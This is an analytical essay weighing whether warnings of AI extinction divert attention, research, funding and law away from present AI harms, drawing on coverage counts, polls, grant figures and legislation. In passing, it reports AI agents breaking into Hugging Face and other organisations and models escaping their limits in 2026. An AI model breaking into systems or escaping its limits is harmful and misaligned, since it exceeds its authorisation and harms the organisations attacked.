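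The critics also gained followers. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic of the industry, all saw sudden jumps on Twitter around the time of the warnings or soon after. Perhaps the warnings made them better known because journalists writing about extinction wanted someone to disagree, and readers then looked up the people quoted. But someone who follows Bender for her views on p(doom) may not have heard of Robert Williams. A critic who spends the summer answering questions about extinction also has less time to talk about police use of AI, which follower counts don't show.

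### How much space extinction gets in the news

If talk of extinction had pushed present harms out of the news, counts of articles might be expected to show it. They show that extinction gets a small share of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news articles from six regions by the kinds of AI risk they mentioned, and allowed an article to count under several headings:

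| Kind of risk | North American articles | European articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Cognitive | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Content safety | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| Existential | 6.7% | 9.0% |

Existential risk got the most coverage in Europe and the Middle East, but even there it appeared in fewer than one in ten articles. Journalists also seem more interested in present harms than researchers are. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage with the research papers in a large catalogue of AI risks. Journalists paid more attention to tangible effects on society, such as economic and environmental damage, misuse and misinformation, while researchers focused more on technical failures. Misinformation ranked seventh among the risks in the research papers but was more prominent in the news.

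These figures make it hard to believe that extinction has taken over AI journalism as a whole. They are less useful for showing whether it has displaced other coverage, because we don't know what newspapers would have printed otherwise. A short item on an inside page also counts as much as a front-page interview. Zhu counted only front pages and evening broadcasts because space there is scarce, and a similar count would better test the critics' complaint.

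The choice of categories also distorts counts of coverage. A heading as broad as "societal" will collect more articles than a narrow one. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) grouped the words used in news and tweets about AI into topics. One news topic, labelled "X-risk Campaigns", combined "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons" and a phrase from the name of a campaign to stop such weapons. Armies already use weapons with some autonomy, so a count based on that label would include some present harms as extinction risks.

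Critics might also be right about the headlines that people remember. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, observes that headlines have been full of "doomers" for several years, whereas a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggested that extinction was not what concerned them. If so, reporters seeking an expert on AI's dangers may be choosing one who is unusually frightened. That is stronger evidence for the complaint about whose voices get heard than for a claim about the number of articles.

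### What people tell pollsters

How worried the public appears to be about extinction from AI depends on the poll question. Meyer (2023), in *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*, reported a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of respondents thought AI could threaten humanity and 22 per cent disagreed. But when YouGov asked people that year to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, only about 17 per cent chose AI or robots, compared with 55 per cent for nuclear war and 38 per cent for climate change. Someone with only slight doubts about AI could agree that it might threaten humanity, but leave it out when limited to three causes.

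A question about which AI dangers should take priority needs the same limit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the MIT panel's top three concerns from a question of this kind. "Loss of consensus reality", the worry that people will no longer agree on basic facts, tied with dangerous AI capabilities at 21.6 per cent. Asking the public the same question at regular intervals would show whether people give present harms lower priority when extinction is in the news.

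Existing surveys suggest that people who worry about existential risk from AI often worry about its present harms too. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared AI might become uncontrollable were also more concerned about misinformation and about regulation being too weak. A finite pool of worry would produce the opposite pattern. The finding doesn't show that one fear causes the other, because a person who distrusts technology companies or governments may well have both.

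Some people who campaign on extreme risk think their message has failed with the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Dangers closer to home concern people more. If campaigners accept this argument, they will have a practical reason to talk about present harms, which would weaken the competition that Zhu described. Critics may not welcome this if the campaigners then use the support they gain to ask for laws about superintelligence.

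All this evidence comes from before the autumn of 2026. The experiments took place in 2024, when readers would seldom have seen an extinction warning as widely shared as Jacob Coxon's. Comparing news, searches and polls from before and after his resignation would be a much harder test of the distraction argument. But coverage of Coxon overlapped with coverage of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face and other organisations, and those break-ins were themselves present harms. If people became more worried about AI's current conduct that autumn, the break-ins might have been the cause, rather than anything Coxon wrote.

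## Whether money, research and law have shifted

Talk of extinction could change what researchers study, what donors fund and what lawmakers enact, even if the public stays as worried about present harms as before. Work on present harms might shrink, or it might grow but lose share because work on extreme risk grows much faster. Papers, grants and laws since 2023 show a good deal of this uneven growth and not much shrinkage. Governments did weaken or postpone some protections against present harms, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with extinction.

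### Research

Roytburg and Miller, who argue that AI safety and AI ethics should unite, measured how far apart the two fields were. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. They also found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations on papers stayed within one community.

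Researchers in the two fields seldom write papers together, but that doesn't mean one field is displacing the other. The yearly total for both fields combined rose from 510 papers in 2020 to 667, 938, 1,181 and then 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 figure is lower, at 1,275, only because two of the largest conferences had not yet published their proceedings. These combined totals don't show whether one field grew at the other's expense.

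The separation is less severe than it looks from the 83.1 per cent figure. Among researchers with at least two papers, 51 per cent had published work matching keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-author links needed to connect one safety or ethics researcher to another. Five links or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random. The same number of links connected only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five links of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of a randomly chosen ethics researcher.

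The choice of keywords matters too. The safety list includes "explainability" and "black-box models", so a paper about explaining a refused loan to the applicant could count as safety. In a trial on hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords picked out 41.3 per cent of the papers that didn't belong, and the ethics keywords 56 per cent. The language model removed most of these mistakes from the final set, but whether a remaining paper counted as safety or ethics still depended on the keywords.

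*Whose Safety?* counts safety and ethics papers separately. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro had language models sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, using a narrower definition of safety than Roytburg and Miller's, centred on misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. They classed as safety only 27 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had, though they agreed on 81 per cent of the ethics papers.

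By one count, safety papers at the conferences rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, but ethics also grew as a share of accepted papers, since the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the total nearly tripled.

Silva and Oduro share the critics' view that safety has overshadowed ethics, and some of their results support it. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, where most AI researchers publish, ethics had fallen to 4.2 per cent of papers by 2025. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers there mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. A university that hires a safety researcher instead of an ethics researcher is therefore unlikely to get research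 on the same harms. Still, the number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025.

The number of safety papers grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. This was soon after the warnings about extinction, but also soon after ChatGPT gave researchers a new kind of system to study. The papers' subjects fit the ChatGPT explanation better. Almost three-quarters were about how models work inside, how to attack them to find their weaknesses, or how to train them to behave. Only 28 papers dealt with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Researchers can study why a chatbot gives out instructions for making a bomb without having an opinion about extinction, though some people study the inner workings of models because they fear losing control of them.

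The best evidence of displacement comes from inside the companies. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues say the companies' attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined as commercial pressures and concern about existential risk took precedence.

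The distraction argument predicts this, but a hurry to sell products could also explain it, since that gives a company reason to neglect bias whatever its staff believe about extinction. Counting papers cannot separate the two explanations, and it leaves out work that companies never publish.

### Money

In 2023 the warnings did not appear to hurt the critics' funding. The AI governance researcher who compared Google searches that year also looked at grants from two American foundations that support AI ethics groups. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023, after the extinction statement. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. These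 figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not a slow decline, because foundations can take months to approve a grant.

Funding did not decline afterwards. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, launched a five-year, $500 million programme to give people a say in how AI develops, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The first grants totalled more than $18 million and included $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes a smaller pool in Europe.

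Money for AI safety grew much faster. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million, 320 times as large as Humanity AI's grant to DAIR. It went to a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who warned of extinction in the autumn of 2026.

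Other safety funders are growing too. The table combines Coefficient Giving's figures with those in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) and compares them with Humanity AI's budget.

| Funder | Main purpose | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety, security and building the field | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly existential risk from AI | About $35 million | About $64 million |
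| Macroscopic | Preventing misuse of AI, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | About $30 million | Up to $100 million |
| Humanity AI | Democracy, workers' rights, education, journalism and the arts | Launched in October | $100 million a year on average, if it spends evenly |

These categories don't match exactly. Manifund, itself a safety funder, warns that many of its figures are estimates and that it counts some money twice because funders give to one another. About 14 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money went to causes other than AI, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025). Humanity AI funds arts projects and other work that few people would call AI ethics, but its budget may leave out grants that its members make on their own. Some safety money also helps people who worry about present harms. For example, Coefficient Giving is granting $68 million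 over three years to Epoch AI, whose estimates of chip ownership are among the best evidence on the concentration of power. But no reasonable adjustment would close the gap between the two largest budgets, which is about ten to one.

Belief in extreme risk explains where AI safety funding goes. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects new donors and wants organisations ready to use their money. But this funding displaces work on present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone to that work. Most of Coefficient Giving's funds come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it is also increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. If Tuna and Moskovitz had never worried about AI, they might have funded more malaria nets rather than research on AI's present harms at the Distributed AI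 Research Institute (DAIR).

A better test is a foundation that supports both causes. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and also pays for meetings at which scientists from several countries discuss extreme risk. It also contributed to an AI safety fund of more than $10 million that AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the meetings in 2025, from a budget for special initiatives, and $150,000 in 2026, from its budget for "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". A group that fights discriminatory software might have applied for that $150,000. The sums are small, but this is the kind of competition that critics describe, and researchers could look for it in other foundations' accounts.

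Unequal growth can do damage even without such a transfer. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to raise salaries to compete for talent. A graduate student who could work on either biased hiring software or runaway AI may choose the field with jobs, and officials may hear more often from the side that can afford more staff. Most of this money arrived in 2026, after the period covered by all three studies of research papers, so they don't measure its effect on what people study.

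### Government institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

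The summit and its institute are one of the better cases for the critics. The summit grew out of the warnings of 2023, and the institute now leaves bias to others. The summit's organisers had argued that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies have the staff and powers to do the work, but otherwise the work will be neglected.

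But talk of extinction does not explain the 2025 change very well. The government dropped the word "safety" as well as the work on bias, and said the change was for national security and economic growth. The institute's new remit also included studying how criminals use AI to make sexual images of children, one of the worst present harms.

In the United States, both concerns initially lost government support at the same time. President Biden's order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025 and three days later signed an order that put deregulation first, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). In June the Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).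 In July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

The same plan kept tests of advanced models for threats to national security, and extreme risk has since regained more attention. By June 2026 Trump had signed another order, which adopted a voluntary safety standard for the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). So the administration ended up treating the two concerns differently, most likely because it was hostile to diversity programmes. It was also removing them from many other parts of government, where nobody was discussing superintelligence. Even *Whose Safety?*, which blames AI safety for a great deal, acknowledges the attack on diversity research and policy.

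The institutes that survived have limited resources. Founders Pledge (2026), which makes grants in this field, describes CAISI, its British counterpart and the European Union's AI Office as small teams that rely on outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. If governments have diverted resources from present harms to preventing extinction, little has reached the officials who test the models.

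### European law

The European Union has postponed rules against present harm, while rules for the most powerful models went ahead. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. That spring, negotiators agreed on the Digital Omnibus, which would change and simplify parts of the Act before then, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The final law delayed the duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

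In August 2026, the European Commission nevertheless gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Applicants rejected by a biased program must wait 16 months longer than planned for the Act's protection, but the Commission can already fine the company that made the underlying model.

Fear of extinction is a poor explanation for the delay. Businesses had complained about the cost of the high-risk duties, and the technical standards for complying with them were late. The Commission also wanted to make European companies more competitive. It could have had the same reasons even if nobody had signed the extinction statement.

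The two dates also make the contrast look sharper than it is. The rules for general-purpose models require developers to respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, which is close to what Gebru and her colleagues asked for in 2023. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, before the rest. The Omnibus also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children.

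### American state law

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so most American AI rules come from the states, which have passed far more laws against present harms than against extreme risk. In 2025 they passed 67 laws on deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Only California and New York passed prominent safety laws for developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. In 2026 legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots, and at least a dozen became law, more than in any other category, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Illinois became the third state with a frontier law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

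Counts of these laws differ. For 2025, Stanford University found 150 and New York University's Center on Technology Policy found 159. For the first half of 2026, the New York centre counted 109, down from 121 a year earlier, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The advocacy group Transparency Coalition counted only 84 for the same six months in *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026). Categories also differ. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* puts frontier models and chatbots under the same heading, so its totals don't separate the two concerns. But deepfake laws outnumber frontier laws by so much that they would remain ahead under any counting method.

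The number of laws is a poor measure of their force, however. In an earlier count of 136 laws from 2025, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that 110 placed no duty on private companies that develop or use AI. Most of those prohibit particular uses of an AI tool, such as making a deepfake of someone. They help victims but place no duty on the companies that Gebru and her colleagues want to hold responsible. By the end of the year, 28 laws did place duties on private companies, though most of these laws covered only particular industries or uses. That is still far more than the two frontier laws, but the gap is much smaller than the one between deepfake laws and frontier laws.

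California shows that a legislature can address both extinction risk and present harms. Its frontier law took effect on 1 January 2026 alongside laws on companion chatbots and on disclosing training data, according to National Law Review. Another law, adopted in the same period, prevents companies sued over harm from defending themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues had argued for much the same principle, that responsibility lies with builders rather than machines.

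The main setback was in Colorado. In 2024 it passed the first general state law on AI, aimed largely at discrimination by systems that make important decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he had reservations about its effect on innovation, and the state has since replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions. A Texas bill of December 2024 resembled Colorado's original law, but the act that took effect in 2026 is not a general AI law. In both states the documented worry was that broad rules would hold back business.

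State rules on AI in employment have become stricter. Early laws mostly required employers to disclose that they used AI, while newer ones also require audits, reports and measures to prevent discrimination, according to National Law Review's *AI Legislation* (2026). Connecticut's 2026 AI law covers employment decisions, chatbots and whistleblower protection.

The Trump administration now opposes both kinds of state law, those on frontier models and those on hiring software, because it objects to state regulation of AI in general. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

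A draft bill in Congress could produce a clearer case of displacement. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft, which would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationwide. In return, it would suspend certain state laws on AI development for three years. Mondaq expects the draft to leave most state laws in place, including, presumably, those on how employers use AI. But a law that makes developers disclose their training data might count as regulating development. If Congress suspended such a law to get national rules on catastrophic risk, critics could name a specific protection that people had lost.

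## Whether warnings of extinction serve the AI companies

Critics who suspect that warnings of extinction are good for business make one or more of three accusations. The first is that the warnings advertise the product, because a machine powerful enough to end the world must be worth buying. The second is that they frighten lawmakers into passing rules that keep rivals out. The third is that they help companies delay liability for harm they already do. A company could be guilty of any one of these without the others. The second and third can even conflict, because a company that frightens lawmakers into licensing AI may end up with more legal duties itself.

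### Do the warnings sell AI?

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about a technology's power. Vinsel (2021) complained in *You're Doing It Wrong* that some critics take a company's boasts at face value and turn the promise into a threat. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* extended the idea from critics to people who are "selling something". Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued in 2023 that doomsday talk brings investment to technology firms.

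The accusation returned in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that companies asking for so much money need to be selling something enormously powerful. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," writes Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College. He thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement.

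Some financial analysts agreed that the warnings help AI companies. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that if AI is so dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more AI to defend themselves. He said such attention was "what you want" before a share sale. But Naveen Sarma of S&P said investors don't ask whether a company might end civilisation. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared the talk would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in Anthropic.

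If extinction talk is advertising, companies should use it most when they want money, and investors should pay more after hearing it. The timing gives the critics some support. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft registration for its share sale. Within the same fortnight, according to Stan (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both filed for share sales, released new flagship models and published papers calling for a global slowdown in AI development. But their chief executives had signed the extinction statement three years earlier, so the share sales cannot explain why they began issuing warnings.

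Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether the warnings helped the company either. Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Months of talk about extinction had evidently not put buyers off. But the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year had grown from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion, Moran reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), and that growth is reason enough to want the shares. The sale price also valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion people were discussing in early October, soon after the most alarming warnings. Even Lennard, who finds the executives' timing suspicious, notes that AI stocks fell while those warnings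 were in the news.

Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to possible shareholders, is a better place to look for a sales pitch. It became public on 26 October and warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

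Long lists of risks are common in IPO filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and most of these 93 pages have nothing to do with extinction. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading by a blogger who is himself worried about extinction, found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing, plays the danger down "quite a lot", and tries to sound like a normal company. If Anthropic believed that fear of extinction sold shares, it would probably have emphasized the risk more in this filing.

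The State of AI, a small news site, adds that warnings had long been easy for Anthropic to make and useful to its brand, whereas a prospectus is a statement to investors for which the company can be held liable. The prospectus is therefore somewhat better evidence than an interview of what Anthropic's managers believe. It still isn't very strong evidence, because the same liability gives a company's lawyers a reason to list anything that could conceivably go wrong.

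The political economist Brian Judge has a different theory of how warnings of extinction serve AI companies. Investors also need to believe that the companies will eventually stop spending so much. Judge argues in *Las advertencias interesadas de las empresas de IA* that existential risk gives the companies a respectable reason to cut back, since they can present a lower budget as caution. This would explain why executives who want to look powerful would also ask for a slowdown. So far, Anthropic doesn't look like it is about to cut back. It has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. But only $69.8 billion is due within a year, so a slowdown could still help it postpone later spending.

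The charge that AI companies use warnings as advertising is most convincing when the warning is about a product the company already has. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous, then released it without disaster. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected companies access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. News of Mythos gives a bank an immediate reason to want the model, or at least protection from it, whereas a warning that some later system may kill everyone does not. The same column notes that executives were by then talking less about extinction and preferred to warn about lost jobs and cyberattacks.

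Companies also seem to prefer subjects other than extinction in their advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping people start businesses.

The break-ins of July 2026 are hard to explain as marketing. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch discussion in which the editor Kirsten Korosec suggested that reports of models escaping their limits might amount to showing off, even if nobody intended it. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the incidents looked more like companies failing to understand what their models were doing. An agent that can break into Hugging Face may impress customers, but they will also wonder what it might do on their own networks.

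### Do they win rules that shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when regulated firms shape the rules to serve themselves. Suppose the government requires a licence for advanced AI, and getting one costs $5 million in testing and paperwork. A company worth a trillion dollars could easily pay that, but a start-up with ten employees might give up. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Anthropic's warnings "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Nation.

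If this charge is true, companies will ask for strict rules and support them when legislators draft them. In May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Soon afterwards, OpenAI proposed exempting less capable models, including open-source ones. The exemption would have protected most start-ups, but not those trying to catch up with OpenAI.

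California then wrote a strict bill, SB 1047. It would have required safety protocols from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. Swoboda and colleagues report that he was concerned it would burden the state's AI companies and that, by focusing on the largest models, it overlooked dangers from smaller ones.

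| When | What companies or their backers did | Could it keep rivals out? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman asked for licences for the most capable systems | Yes, by making it more expensive to catch up |
| August 2024 | OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did Google and Meta; Anthropic gave the amended bill qualified support | No, the opponents were resisting duties on themselves |
| August 2025 | Investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million, to fight state AI rules they considered too strict | No, start-ups would escape the same rules |
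| September 2025 | Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's milder law on frontier models | Hardly, since its strictest duties fall on the largest developers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI called for national rules | Only if they burden small firms more than large ones |
| September 2026 | AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House | No, because it binds nobody |

Most of this record doesn't look like an attempt to shut out rivals, because rules that apply only above a high threshold of cost or revenue fall mainly on the companies that critics accuse of wanting them. OpenAI's behaviour suggests the more ordinary motive of avoiding regulation. It supported a licensing system that was only an idea. It opposed a bill that could soon have become law, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks instead.

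Capture can also mean getting weak rules, especially if a weak national law replaces stricter state laws. This version of the charge fits the voluntary accord and the lobbying against SB 1047 much better than exclusion does. *Nature* made a similar charge when it said that doomsday talk weakens arguments for regulating the industry. But the companies' opposition to SB 1047 fits that claim poorly too, because the bill dealt with catastrophic risk and had the support of people who feared extinction.

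A critic who counts both a company's support for a law and its opposition to it as evidence of regulatory capture has made the accusation impossible to disprove. To test the accusation, one has to identify the rule the company wants and who it would burden.

The companies also disagree with one another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the backers of Leading the Future. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Sacks could see the donation as more of the same strategy, but if so, it has not won Anthropic much favour in Washington. Nolan reports that in the same month Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also warns in its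 prospectus that a serious incident could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business.

Swoboda and his co-authors observe that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually played down the risks of their products. They had good reason to, since alarm tends to bring regulation. The comparison isn't perfect, because warnings about AI also suggest that it is powerful, which could attract customers in a way that warnings about cigarettes would not. But it still shows that frightening the public is a risky way to get favourable laws.

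### Do they put off liability?

A company that talks about a possible catastrophe in 2035 can look responsible without paying anyone today, because nobody can claim damages for a catastrophe that has not happened. A worker traumatised by labelling violent text, or an artist whose pictures went into a training set, could ask for money now. Lennard's complaint that extinction is a convenient subject for executives is strongest on this point.

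If this charge is right, we should expect a company to warn about future systems while resisting duties that apply to present ones. OpenAI has done both. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to require licences. A month later, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. That classification would have brought heavier duties under the AI Act.

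That is good evidence that OpenAI wanted fewer duties, but not that talk of extinction helped it get them. The lobbying came before the warnings of 2023, and companies with no opinion on extinction lobby in the same way. Swoboda and his co-authors also mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that restrictive agreements kept employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. If the complaint was right, OpenAI was discouraging some warnings about danger while its chief executive gave others.

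Warnings can also increase a company's liability. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A company that has spent years describing a danger will find it difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, an estimate that a lawyer trying to protect the company from such a lawsuit would probably not have advised him to give.

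Anthropic may be unable to pay for the worst outcomes. It says in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The victims would then bear much of the loss, which is a reason to put duties on companies before an accident instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. This reason applies far more to an AI-assisted pandemic than to a wrongly rejected job application, for which a company could easily pay.

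### Warnings from people with less to gain

All three charges are about companies, but many of the people giving warnings don't run one. Brauner and Chan (2023) pointed out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than 100 professors of AI had signed the extinction statement. Some professors receive money from the industry, which was one of Gebru's complaints, but the advertising charge still fits them badly because they have no model to sell. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and the TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha distinguished him from executives because he had made a professional sacrifice for his opinion.

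Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further than any executive. According to Phillips, they announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States had a strict safety regime. If warnings of extinction led to such a law, investors would lose much of what they had just paid for.

It is harder to tell whether employees who stay gain from their warnings. Evan Hubinger and others warned of extinction while working for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares. Its employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal, so many of them had money at stake. A warning could raise the share price by making the technology seem powerful, or lower it by making regulation seem likely.

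Lazar and colleagues wrote that if the executives really believed existing AI or its immediate successors might wipe us out, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. None of them has done so. This test of sincerity is fair to someone who thinks the danger is immediate and that stopping would remove it. But an executive who expects rivals to carry on might sincerely believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing, though that belief is also very convenient for the executive.

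Amodei has since made a promise that outsiders can check. In September he called for the whole industry to slow down, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not do so on its own. But on the day the shares began trading, Amodei said Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe, and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If Anthropic delays a profitable model while competitors release theirs, that will be much better evidence of sincerity than another essay. New shareholders will have little power to stop or demand such a delay, because the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote.

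### Opponents of regulation use the argument too

People who want less regulation also say that talk of extinction distracts from real problems. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and governments, told Fox News in September 2026 that fear of extinction was a "doomsday cult" with no basis in technical reality. He blamed effective altruism for it and wanted Americans to think about using AI to create jobs and prosperity. Townhall (2026), a conservative website, agreed and listed fraud, deepfakes, privacy abuses and biased outputs as the risks that deserve attention.

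Bender could have written much of that list, and she and Gebru also trace the fear of extinction to an ideology. But Townhall concludes that companies need few new rules, because existing laws against fraud, hacking and discrimination already provide many of the tools needed, and it says speculation must not create "a permanent regulatory empire". Bender rejects the same warning but wants many new rules for companies, such as a duty to disclose their training data.

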